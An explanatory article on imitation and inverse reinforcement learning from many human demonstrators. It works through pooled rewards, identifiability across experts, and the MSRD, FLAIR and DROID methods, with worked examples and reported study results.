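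Newer policies learn a distribution of actions instead of a single best guess. Some train one network to compress the demonstrated action into a hidden code and another to reconstruct the action from the code and the state. When the robot acts on its own, it draws a code at random. Diffusion and flow policies instead start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. Either kind can steer left on one run and right on the next.

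Datres and colleagues worked out when these policies lose some of the options. To tell two equally common options apart without error, the hidden code has to carry at least one bit of information about the demonstrated action. But training usually penalizes such information, because the robot won't have a demonstrated action to encode later, and too strong a penalty removes that bit. In diffusion and flow policies, smoothness causes the difficulty. If similar noise always produces similar actions, then some noise between the noise for "left" and the noise for "right" will produce "straight ahead". The policy must either jump sharply from one option to the other or hit the obstacle on some runs.

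In practice, these policies may owe little of their success to representing several different possible actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly those that demand high precision. In one benchmark, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round either side of it. When the researchers placed the robot where both sides were equally good and sampled many actions, all of them went to the same side. They also had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions. This should fail badly if a policy mixes left and right, but success fell by only two to four percentage points on three tasks.

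Pan and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from computing an action in several supervised steps with some noise added in training. In their experiments, flow beat regression by 78% to 58% with human demonstrations, but by only 72% to 64% with demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. Variety in the human data may therefore account for part of the original gap. Datres and colleagues also found that standard simulated benchmarks contain few situations with several distinct demonstrated actions, so good scores on them are weak evidence of how a policy would cope with a household whose members disagree.

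Even a policy that keeps both options open has no information about which one the current user wants. A car that can turn either way may turn right when its passenger needs to go left. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for driving could express conflicting left and right decisions, but was inconsistent in complex city traffic when it had no route to follow.

### One reward for Ruth and Omar

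Inferring a reward from pooled data raises a similar problem. Suppose that 75% of a robot's users are like Ruth (D = 2), who takes the long route round the laptop 88% of the time, and 25% are like Omar (D = −2), who takes it 12% of the time. If everyone supplies the same number of recordings, the pooled share of long routes is

0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.69

The robot takes these for the choices of one person and, with beta still at 1, looks for the D that would produce them:

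D = ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80

A robot that maximises this reward takes the long route for everybody, so Omar's group loses 2 points on every trip. The learned preference, D = 0.80, is also lower than the average preference, which is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. If each step subtracts one point, as before, D = 0.80 corresponds to a penalty of 3.8 points for crossing the laptop, compared with 5 for Ruth and 1 for Omar.

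| Users like Ruth | Share of long routes | Fitted D | Fitted laptop penalty | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 2.00 | 5.0 | Always long |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 3.8 | Always long |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 3.0 | Indifferent |
| 25% | 0.31 | −0.80 | 2.2 | Always short |

With equal groups, the robot concludes that nobody cares which way it goes, when in fact everybody does.

The 75% majority gets what it wants on this table, but it might not on another. Suppose the long way round takes four extra steps instead of three. Ruth still prefers it, because the detour loses four points and crossing the laptop loses five. But the pooled reward's penalty for crossing is 3.8, a trade-off that none of the users would make, so the robot now carries coffee over the laptop against the wishes of three quarters of them.

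Differences in skill do less damage here. If we pool Ruth's recordings with an equal number from Pete, who shares her goal but manages the long route only 73% of the time, the fitted D is 1.42, which is too low, but the robot still takes the route they both want.

Copying the mixture doesn't solve the problem either. A perfect generative clone of the 75/25 group takes the long route on 69% of trips no matter who is asking, though Omar took it on only 12% of his own. Pooling the trips also hides the fact that the group is divided, because one careless person with D = 2 and a beta of 0.4 would leave exactly the same record. If the robot keeps a separate record for each person, the difference is obvious after a few trips.

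### Three pilots, a peg and a fried egg

Researchers encountered differences between demonstrators early on. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) used recordings of people flying a simulated aircraft to build an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) later described the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew out, turned twice, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. A flight could contain up to 1,000 control actions, so the full record held about 90,000. For each of the seven stages, the program learned four decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules, with one tree each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps.

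The researchers built a separate autopilot for each person, because people flew the same plan in different ways. The preferred way to hold a steady height is to adjust the throttle, since a faster aircraft gets more lift, but a pilot can also keep correcting with the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down. Both strategies serve the same goal, but pooling the pilots' data could still have caused trouble, because nothing explicitly linked the decision trees for the different controls. A pooled autopilot might have learned one pilot's use of the throttle and another's use of the elevators, and corrected its height twice or not at all.

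Later papers draw different lessons from the experiment. Chen's thesis says the pilots differed so much that it was more practical to learn from a single trajectory. Gombolay says it was more practical to learn a separate policy for each person. Bain and Sammut's account supports Gombolay, because the researchers separated the data by pilot and not by flight. Variation within one pilot's flights was much less of a problem. Pruning the trees removed many inconsistent actions, and the resulting rules flew very smoothly. The researchers' design shows that they expected pooling the pilots' data to cause trouble, but the experiment doesn't measure how much, since they report no pooled autopilot for comparison.

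Thirty years later, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) did measure it in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm has to put a nut on a peg. Some people reach across the table and then down, others down and then across, usually without noticing they have made a choice. The researchers trained a policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, then added demonstrations from one other person at a time and retrained it.

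With a square nut, the original policy succeeded 39% of the time. Fifty more demonstrations from the same operator raised this to 54%, but fifty from the least compatible operator lowered it to 27%. In a task where the arm had to open a drawer and put a hammer inside, five demonstrations from one newcomer cut success from 25% to 4%. The researchers also tried two other kinds of policy, including one designed to represent two different behaviours. On the two tasks where they compared all three kinds, adding the least compatible operator's demonstrations made all three worse.

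These results are harder to interpret because the operators differed in skill as well as strategy. In the square-nut data, the two less helpful newcomers came from a group rated "okay", while the two more helpful operators came from a group rated "better", so some of the harm may have come from poorer demonstrations rather than conflicting ones.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to detect conflicts automatically by training five copies of the policy and checking how much they disagreed in each state. Where they disagreed a lot, the state was unfamiliar and the method accepted any new action. Where they agreed, the method accepted a new action only to the extent that the action resembled the predicted one. This filtering raised the least compatible operator's result on the square nut task from 27% to 37%, still slightly below the policy without any new data. It didn't improve that operator's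 result on the hammer task. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object that resemblance to an expert policy is a poor measure of quality, because good demonstrators can have different styles.

Giving people feedback worked better than filtering. In a test with a real robot arm, four newcomers guided a pan by hand to slide a fried egg onto a plate. The original operator had tilted the pan forwards, and a policy trained on those demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. When the newcomers demonstrated however they liked, such as by tilting the pan sideways, success fell to 30%. They then watched some of the original operator's demonstrations, tried to match that style and got feedback on where their movements conflicted with it. With their new demonstrations, success rose to 85%. All four did the uninstructed round first, so practice may explain part of the gain. But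 feedback also helped in a simulated task with 16 people, who were randomly assigned to get it or not. Success was 16% with feedback and 10% without.

This approach aligns the demonstrators with the robot. That does no harm if nobody cares how the arm reaches a nut. But Gandhi and colleagues point out that if the first demonstrator pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer every later user towards doing the same, whatever they prefer.

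### Many operators, one large model

Those policies were small networks trained on a few dozen demonstrations. The robot models of 2025 and 2026 learn from hundreds of thousands, which might be enough that differences between operators no longer matter. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, says that diversity often matters more for learning than the number of demonstrations. It counts variation in how people do the same task as one kind of diversity.

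In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of diversity separately, using AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations by skilled operators on a single type of robot. Variety in tasks and scenes helped. They trained models on different samples, each a tenth of the data, and then adapted them to four household tasks such as folding shorts. The average score was 0.33 out of 1 when the sample came from only a few scenes, 0.36 when it included only the most relevant tasks, and 0.46 when it was spread across all tasks and scenes.

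Shi and colleagues argue that a model should keep the differences between operators' paths but discard the differences in their speed. Large models predict a short sequence of movements at once, known as an action chunk. If two operators move a slice of bread along exactly the same path, but one is three times as fast, the faster operator's chunk covers the whole path while the slower operator's covers only the first third. The training data then contains two conflicting chunks for the same situation.

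The remedy first trains a small network to predict the usual speed from the camera images, then stretches or compresses each recorded chunk to match that speed, within limits. Applying this throughout training raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as the model gained from 2.5 times as much pre-training data. When the correction was applied only to the data for a particular task, 60 demonstrations did better than 120 uncorrected ones on both tasks tested. Differences between operators therefore don't cancel out on their own, even in a very large dataset.

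The correction is a form of pooling, since it replaces everyone's speed with a typical one. It works because an average speed is usually workable, whereas averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right leads to a collision. (Shi and colleagues exclude tasks like table tennis, where speed affects the result.) But people can also care about speed. One user may want a hot drink as soon as possible, while another is frightened by a fast arm next to her face. The correction discards both preferences as noise. The gains come only from removing differences in speed, so they don't show whether keeping the differences in path helped.

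Another approach is to keep the differences between demonstrations and label them. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from good and bad demonstrations, failures and the runs of earlier models. They say that training naively on such a mixture produces a model that averages the different behaviours, so they labelled each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked any segment that contained a mistake. Many recordings also came with detailed instructions or an image of the next intermediate goal.

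The obstacle example shows why this works. If each recording is labeled "left" or "right", least squares finds −1 for the first label and +1 for the second, so the robot no longer steers straight ahead. When π0.7 runs, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace, set at the 15th percentile of recorded lengths for the task. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison, including making espresso and folding laundry. The difference was largest in successes per hour.

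Labels help only with the differences they describe. The labels for length, quality and mistakes mainly describe skill, and the standard prompt specifies the same fast, high-quality performance for every user. The model could probably slow down for the user who is frightened of the arm, because it has learned what slower runs look like. For a choice such as cereal or milk first, somebody would have to put the preference in the instruction, because the robot can't learn from these labels which user prefers which.

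### What two people can reveal together

The harm described so far comes from treating different people as one person. If the robot knows how they differ, it can learn more from them together than from any one of them. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which this is possible for people who share a reward function.

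They start from the ambiguity in one person's behaviour. In the noisily rational model with beta = 1, a reward function explains a person's choices if it has the form

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v in the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, γ is her discount factor, and v(s) is how well she can expect to do from state s onwards. The robot can observe π but not v, and every choice of v gives a reward that fits her behaviour, so one person's behaviour leaves one free number, v(s), for each state. But if two people share a reward, the formula has to give the same r for both, which can rule out nearly all choices of v.

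In a simple example, a mug is either on a desk or on the kitchen counter. Each round, a person either leaves it or moves it to the other place. The person loses 1 point for moving it and earns 1 point for each round that starts with the mug on the desk. Nora and Sam have the same reward function, but Nora considers only the current round (γ = 0), while Sam plans ahead (γ = 0.9).

Wherever the mug is, Nora values leaving it 1 point more than moving it, so she leaves it 73% of the time. Her behaviour shows how much she dislikes moving it, but not which place she prefers. Sam leaves the mug on the desk 92% of the time, and when it is on the counter he moves it to the desk 60% of the time. The robot can't tell from this behaviour alone whether Sam enjoys having the mug on the desk, or likes the act of moving it there and dislikes moving it away.

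Together, they settle the matter:

1. Sam's choices at the desk correspond to a preference of 2.42 points for leaving the mug there. Nora's correspond to 1 point, and since she ignores the future, that must be the cost of moving.
2. The other 1.42 points of Sam's preference must come from the future. With γ = 0.9, starting the next round at the desk is worth 1.42 / 0.9 = 1.58 points more to him than starting it at the counter.
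3. Putting this into the formula for leaving the mug in each place gives

r(desk, leave) − r(counter, leave) = ln(0.919 / 0.396) + (1 − 0.9) × 1.58 = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.00

The robot has now recovered the true value of the desk and the whole reward function, except for a constant added everywhere, which never affects anyone's choices.

Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test. When two people act in the same environment with different known discount factors, write each action as a table of transition probabilities, with a row for the present state and a column for the next one. Subtract the tables of the other actions from the table of the first and stack the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stack, meaning the number of independent rows, is one less than the number of states. For the mug, with semicolons between rows,

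leave − move = [1 0; 0 1] − [0 1; 1 0] = [1 −1; −1 1]

The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is 1, which is what the test requires for two states.

Now suppose the only two actions are turning the handle left and turning it right, and both leave the mug where it is. The two tables are identical, so their difference is all zeros and its rank is 0. The test fails because neither action changes the future. How far ahead Sam plans makes no difference to his choice, so he and Nora behave the same way. The robot can learn which way they like the handle to point, but never whether they prefer the desk or the counter.

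The general version also covers people in different environments. It has two unknown values for each state, one for each person, and all but one of these must be determined. For every action a, write a block of rows

(I − γ₁T₁ₐ, I − γ₂T₂ₐ)

where T is the table of transition probabilities, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two people. The stacked blocks must have a rank of twice the number of states minus one. The test extends to three or more people, and it becomes easier to pass if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

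The two "experts" in this mathematics need not be different people. Ruth at two tables with detours of different lengths counts as two experts, provided that her reward stays the same. Observing one person in varied situations can therefore provide some of the same information as observing several people, without the risk that their goals conflict.

### What the choices leave open

Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many people the robot watches. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or stock prices. Suppose the kitchen's temperature varies and nobody can adjust it. Nora may hate the cold, but she loses the same number of points to it whether she moves the mug or not. The loss therefore doesn't affect her choices, and the robot can't learn about it by watching her or anyone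 else.

This gap is harmless as long as nobody can control the temperature. If somebody later connects the robot to the thermostat, the robot will have to act on a preference that none of its demonstrations could show. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study a more modest aim. They give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts, even if it isn't the true reward, leads to the best policy in a particular new environment.

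The test also assumes that the robot knows each person's discount factor, which can't be observed directly. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of doctors taking patients off a ventilator. The doctors may share a goal, but those who wean patients more aggressively put more weight on the immediate change in the patient's state.

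Yao and colleagues show that, in the noisily rational case, if the robot assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits everybody's behaviour, which at least reveals the error, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be false. For example, if the robot believes that Sam's discount factor is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, the calculation above gives the desk a value of 2.26 points per round instead of 1, and this false reward fits both Sam's and Nora's choices perfectly.

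More demonstrators can help when their discount factors are unknown. Yao and colleagues developed methods that estimate the shared reward and each person's discount factor together. In their experiments with more than two experts, a single reward could fit everyone only for a small set of discount factors, so in many cases both the reward and the discount factors could be identified in practice. Unlike Rolland and colleagues' condition, which is a theorem, this is an observation from particular test problems.

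The shared reward is a stronger assumption than the known discount factors. Nora leaves the mug 73% of the time in both places, which the robot attributed to her thinking only about the present. But she would make the same choices if she planned ahead as Sam does, didn't care where the mug stands, and still lost 1 point for moving it. A robot that assumes a shared reward will infer that she likes the desk and is short-sighted, and may start bringing the mug to her desk to help her.

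Whether many demonstrators help therefore depends on what they have in common and what the robot records about them. Differences in surroundings and patience make values easier to learn when people share a reward and the robot is given or can infer how their situations and discount factors differ. Differences in strategy ruin a policy that averages them but do little harm once the robot can distinguish the strategies, and Chen's Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation uses them to refine the estimate of the shared reward. Differences in skill mostly make what the robot learns less precise, and quality labels can limit the damage. Differences in goals do the most harm when demonstrations are pooled, because the robot has no single reward to find.

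## How can a robot separate a shared goal from personal strategies?

Ruth carries the mug round the laptop, while Helen uses a lid and goes straight across, but they have the same goal. If a robot pools their demonstrations, it mixes the two methods. Learning a separate reward function for each woman leaves the robot with only half the data for each, which makes reward ambiguity worse. A compromise is to learn one shared reward function plus a small personal addition for each of them.

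Letian Chen, Matthew Gombolay and their colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed this idea in three methods, MSRD, FLAIR and DROID. The difficulty is making sure that the shared part is the goal and not something else the demonstrators happen to have in common.

### Learning a reward by detecting imitations

MSRD and FLAIR build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Maximum entropy IRL needs Z, the sum of exponentials over all possible trajectories. Z is easy to compute when there are only two routes across a table, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, and the robot often doesn't know the transition probabilities.

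AIRL avoids the sum by borrowing from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. Here the robot's policy produces the imitations. The other network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator:

P(demonstrator) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where π is the probability that the robot's current policy takes that action, and f is a learned score. Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator adjusts f to tell the demonstrator and the robot apart, and then the policy changes so as to collect more of the reward f − ln π. This reward is high for actions that the demonstrator takes more often than the robot does.

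Suppose Ruth takes the long route 88% of the time and the robot starts by choosing at random. If the discriminator gets the same number of trips from each, its best estimate is that a long trip has a 64% chance of being Ruth's and a short trip has a 19% chance. These estimates correspond to an f of −0.13 for the long route and −2.13 for the short one. The robot therefore receives a reward of 0.57 for taking the long route and −1.43 for the short one, so it takes the long route more often. Once it does so 88% of the time, the discriminator can no longer tell their trips apart, and every trip earns a reward of zero. The two values of f still differ by 2 points, which is how much more Ruth values the long route.

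In tasks with many steps, f turns out to be a poor reward function. At the end of training it equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, so it is only the policy in another form. Like a cloned policy, it would still favour swinging left after the laptop had moved. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score:

f = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

where γ is the discount factor. The function g is the reward and depends only on the current state. The function h absorbs the value of being in a state because of what can follow from it. This is the same kind of quantity that Rolland and colleagues could not determine by watching one person.

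Fu and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, an action taken in a given state must always have the same outcome, and all the states must be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The proof covers a dislike of having coffee above a laptop, but not Nora's dislike of moving the mug, because that depends on the action.

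Two simulated experiments tested whether the learned rewards transfer. In the first, the robot had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only robots trained using AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while those trained with other methods had learned to follow the old path, which was now blocked. In the second, a four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and then the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. The AIRL reward transferred to the altered robot, and a new policy trained on it turned the robot to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs. This policy scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy copied from the original demonstrations, but that was less than half the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward.

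Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,839 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. All the demonstrations came from policies that the researchers had trained on the true reward, so none of these tests involved people who differ.

### One task reward and several strategy rewards

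Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), also called Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation, extends AIRL to groups. Chen and colleagues write the reward behind strategy i as

reward i = task reward + αᵢ × strategy reward i

where αᵢ is a weight that the researchers choose in advance. With Ruth and Helen, the task reward should favour a mug on the desk and a dry laptop. Ruth's strategy reward should favour keeping away from the laptop, and Helen's should favour having the lid on.

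MSRD represents the task reward and each strategy reward with a separate neural network. During training, it penalises the size of the strategy rewards so that they contain only what the task reward can't explain. The penalty reflects an assumption that people care more about completing the task than about doing it in their own style. MSRD also assumes that every demonstration is close to optimal for the task, and it needs each demonstration to be labelled with the strategy it follows.

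The algorithm takes the strategies in turn. For each one, it does the following:

1. It runs the robot's current policy for that strategy several times.
2. It draws some demonstrations with the same strategy label.
3. It trains a discriminator to tell the two sets apart, using the task reward plus the strategy reward as the score f. This step adjusts both networks, while the penalty pulls the strategy reward towards zero.
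4. It scores the robot's runs with the combined reward and improves the policy accordingly.

It then moves on to the next strategy and repeats the whole cycle until the results settle. Helen's demonstrations never change Ruth's strategy reward, but both women's demonstrations change the task reward, so the task reward tends to capture what helps explain everyone's behaviour.

An earlier design gave each strategy its own complete reward function and trained the task reward to imitate them all. This is the usual form of distillation. Chen and colleagues considered this design inefficient because the penalty would hold the strategies' rewards close to a task reward that hadn't learned anything yet. In the final version, the task reward learns directly from the discriminator.

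### What decides which part is shared?

Demonstrations alone don't determine how to split each person's total reward into a shared task reward and a personal strategy reward. With any task reward, the robot can reproduce each person's total by putting the difference into that person's strategy reward. The theorem about state-only rewards doesn't resolve this, because at best it determines the totals. The penalty determines which split the robot chooses.

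A small illustration, which isn't taken from the MSRD paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot has correctly inferred how much weight three people give to keeping the mug level: 3 for Ruth, 3 for Helen and 0 for Omar. It now has to divide each weight into a shared part c and a personal part. If the penalty is the sum of the squared personal parts, the robot minimises

(3 − c)² + (3 − c)² + (0 − c)²

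and the best c is the mean, 2. If the penalty is the sum of their absolute sizes, it minimises

|3 − c| + |3 − c| + |0 − c|

and the best c is the median, 3.

| Penalty | Shared weight | Ruth's part | Helen's part | Omar's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Absolute | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The totals are the same in both rows, so the robot would treat these three people identically under either penalty. The choice of penalty matters when the robot meets a fourth person and has only the task reward to guide it. With the squared penalty, it uses a weight that none of the three holds. With the absolute penalty, it uses the majority's weight and treats Omar's indifference as particular to him. The MSRD paper is ambiguous about which penalty it uses. Its formula takes the norm of a single number, which is the absolute value, but the text calls the penalty "L2-regularization",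 which usually refers to squares.

Neither penalty can separate a goal from a habit that all the demonstrators share. If everybody in an office carries the mug in a wide arc because a chair used to stand in the way, the robot learns the arc as part of the task reward. The method works best when the demonstrators differ in everything except the goal, but a robot can't check from the demonstrations whether they do.

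### Twenty pendulums and three table-tennis strokes

Chen and colleagues tested this separation on two simulated tasks where they knew the true rewards. In the first, a cart had to keep a pendulum upright, and the demonstrations followed 20 strategies, such as leaning the pendulum slightly to one side or rocking the cart back and forth. In the second, a one-legged robot had to move forwards, and the two strategies were hopping and crawling. The researchers scored a varied set of good and bad runs with both the learned and the true task reward, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

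| | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, true task reward | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper, true task reward | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Pendulum, true strategy rewards (average) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Hopper, hopping strategy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Hopper, crawling strategy | 0.93 | 0.82 |

MSRD recovered the pendulum's task reward almost perfectly, while AIRL's single reward mixed the task with some of the strategies. MSRD's advantage was much smaller for the hopper. This may be because the hopper had only two strategies, compared with the pendulum's 20, which made it harder to tell what all the strategies had in common, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

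For the strategy rewards, the researchers trained AIRL separately on each strategy. The pendulum result favours MSRD, but only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.043), which checks for a difference in one direction. It would not have been significant at the usual 5% level on a two-tailed test. In a further check, 16 of the 20 strategy rewards scored demonstrations of their own strategy highest.

These tests favoured MSRD because the strategies came from an algorithm that trained each simulated demonstrator on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from the others. MSRD assumes that rewards are sums of this kind. The results show that MSRD can separate the parts of a reward that researchers built as a sum, but real people's rewards may not have this form.

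In the table-tennis experiment, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand to return balls with a push, a slice or a topspin stroke, from both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and it returned 90% successfully with topspin, its best stroke. The students' successful returns also had a higher average score under the learned task reward (1.48) than copies that the researchers had altered so that they failed to return the ball (1.28).

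However, the researchers assigned the students' strategies. They showed a video of each stroke, kept only recordings that closely resembled the assigned stroke, and gave the algorithm the labels. The experiment shows that one system can learn three distinct strokes from human guidance, but not that it can discover how ten people prefer to play. The researchers also reported no results for AIRL on the real robot.

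### Users who arrive one at a time

In a home, nobody labels users' strategies, and some users arrive only after training has started. In *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022) listed MSRD's need for strategy labels and for all users to be present before training as drawbacks, and described a method that requires neither. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022) developed the method further in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (FLAIR).

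FLAIR keeps a small collection of prototype strategies, each with its own policy and strategy reward. When a new person gives a demonstration, it proceeds as follows:

1. It tries to imitate the demonstration by mixing the policies it already has. At each moment, every prototype proposes an action, and the robot carries out a weighted average of the proposals. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. FLAIR tries random sets of weights, up to 2,000 of them in the pendulum task, and runs the resulting mixtures in simulation.
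2. It measures how closely the states visited by each mixture match those in the demonstration. If a mixture is close enough, FLAIR adopts it for this person and trains no new policy.
3. If none is close enough, it trains a new policy on this demonstration with AIRL and compares it with the best mixture. The new policy becomes a prototype only if it fits better.
4. It updates the shared task reward and the strategy rewards.

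As the left-or-right example showed, averaging actions can steer a robot into an obstacle. FLAIR reduces this danger by running every mixture before adopting it, since a mixture that hits the obstacle won't look like either demonstration. Averages often make sense in table tennis, where a mixture of topspin and slice, for example, looks much like a push.

The last step adds a new kind of training called between-class discrimination. MSRD's penalty keeps strategy rewards small but doesn't make them distinct from one another. FLAIR also trains each strategy reward to recognise how much of its strategy a demonstration contains. If a player's stroke is 60% topspin and 40% slice, then under the topspin reward it should be 0.6 times as probable as the demonstration that defines topspin. Under the noisily rational model, this means that

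exp(reward of her stroke) = 0.6 × exp(reward of pure topspin)

and her stroke should score ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51 points, less than pure topspin. Under the slice reward, it should score about 0.92 points less than a pure slice. A stroke with no topspin in it should get as low a topspin score as possible.

With ten simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks, FLAIR formed between three and seven prototypes on average. Finding a good mixture took 77% fewer practice runs than training a policy with AIRL to the same standard. The correlation between the learned and the true task reward was 0.95 for the pendulum, but 0.61 for landing a spacecraft and 0.58 for a two-legged walker. MSRD's near-perfect result for the pendulum is therefore a poor guide to harder tasks. In the same comparison, MSRD's policies earned less reward on the lander and the walker than policies AIRL learned from each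 demonstration separately, so sharing a reward doesn't always improve performance, at least when every method gets the same number of practice runs.

### Did the users recognise their own strokes?

Chen and colleagues then tested FLAIR's mixtures on people who chose their own way of playing. One participant first demonstrated four strokes (push, slice, topspin and lob), which became the prototypes. Then 28 college students each showed the robot their preferred stroke five times. FLAIR picked the closest of 20 ready-made mixtures for each student. The researchers compared this mixture with the one that fitted the student worst, and with a new policy trained on the student's demonstrations with a limit of 20 runs on the robot.

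The students came back to watch the robot play and rated every shot without being told which method had produced it. The task score reflects how well the robot returned the ball, and the strategy score reflects how well it matched the student's style.

| | Task score (16 to 80) | Strategy score (24 to 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Policy learned from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |
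| Worst-fitting mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The best-fitting mixture scored significantly higher than the policy learned from scratch on both measures, and one student described it as "exactly what I want". The gap in strategy scores between the best- and worst-fitting mixtures is good evidence that FLAIR's measure of fit reflects differences people notice.

But the advantage over learning from scratch was modest for style, about 0.3 points per question on a five-point scale, and larger for the task, about 0.6 points. Even the worst-fitting mixtures got a slightly higher average task score than the policies learned from scratch, so much of the task advantage probably came from well-trained prototypes. Several students called the policies learned from scratch "jerky" or "noisy", and longer training might have fixed this.

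The study also tested only part of FLAIR. The prototype policies came from behaviour cloning, with corrections while the robot practised, and the robot added no new strategies as students arrived. The ratings support mixing policies as a quick way to personalise a robot, but provide no evidence about whether the robot had separated the students' common goal from their styles.

In a larger simulated test, FLAIR received 100 demonstrations in sequence. It created 17 prototypes for the pendulum, ten for the lander and six for the walker, and performed at least as well as it had with ten demonstrations. However, only five of the demonstrations were original strategies. The researchers made the other 95 by mixing those five with random weights, which is the kind of variety FLAIR can represent. Five prototypes would have been enough, but FLAIR created more than three times as many for the pendulum.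 A hundred real people would probably vary in ways that no mixture of five strategies could reproduce.

### The influence of early users

The prototypes FLAIR stores depend on the order in which people give demonstrations. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, a mixture always lies between existing prototypes. Suppose three people want the robot to carry a mug at heights of 20, 25 and 30 centimetres, and that averaging two policies averages their heights. If the people wanting 20 and 30 come first, the robot can serve the third with an equal mixture of their two prototypes. If the person wanting 25 comes first, the robot can't reach 20 or 30 by mixing, so it ends up with three prototypes.

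Chen and colleagues also warn that early demonstrations can bias the task reward if they aren't diverse, which is a more serious problem than an inefficient collection of prototypes. If the first ten users all have laptops on their desks, the robot may treat a wide detour around them as part of carrying coffee, and make the same detour for an eleventh user who has no laptop. A loose threshold for accepting mixtures would make this worse, because the robot would settle for a rough approximation of an unusual user's strategy.

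"Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations" suggests training FLAIR on a representative set of strategies before anyone takes it home, or letting it use new prototypes to explain old demonstrations. Someone would still have to decide which people count as representative. FLAIR can also forget some of what it learned from earlier users, because it relies on AIRL, whose learned reward keeps changing as the policy changes.

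### Learning from recordings of Mars drives

AIRL, MSRD and FLAIR all let the robot practise while it learns. This is out of the question for NASA's Curiosity rover, where a failed experiment could mean losing the vehicle, and no simulator captures the terrain well enough. In 2023, Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, in *DROID*, presented a version of the shared-and-personal split that learns from recordings alone. The name stands for Dual Reward and Policy Offline Inverse Distillation. (A well-known dataset of robot demonstrations is also called DROID, but it has no connection with this method.)

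DROID splits Q-values as well as rewards. A Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow an action, and DROID takes the action with the highest estimate. Each person's Q-value is the sum of a shared part and a personal part. One penalty pushes the personal Q-values towards zero, and another does the same for the personal rewards. A planner with only two recorded drives can therefore benefit from everybody else's knowledge of how to reach a destination.

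DROID makes two further changes to deal with the lack of practice. It keeps its reward estimates close to a neutral starting value for actions that nobody took, so it doesn't assign them high rewards without data. It also directly raises the reward of the actions people took.

The researchers collected routes that 37 human planners had designed for Curiosity on 154 Martian days. Each planner contributed only two to five days. Each route had a start, a midpoint and a goal, and nine features described the ground along it, such as roughness, slope and how much of it the cameras had missed. The researchers held back one day per planner to test the method on unfamiliar terrain.

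| On unfamiliar terrain | DROID | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Final distance from the goal | 0.28 | 2.76 |
| Mismatch between the two routes | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Distance from the planner's chosen waypoint | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Log-likelihood of the planner's choices (higher is better) | −18.5 | −17.4 |

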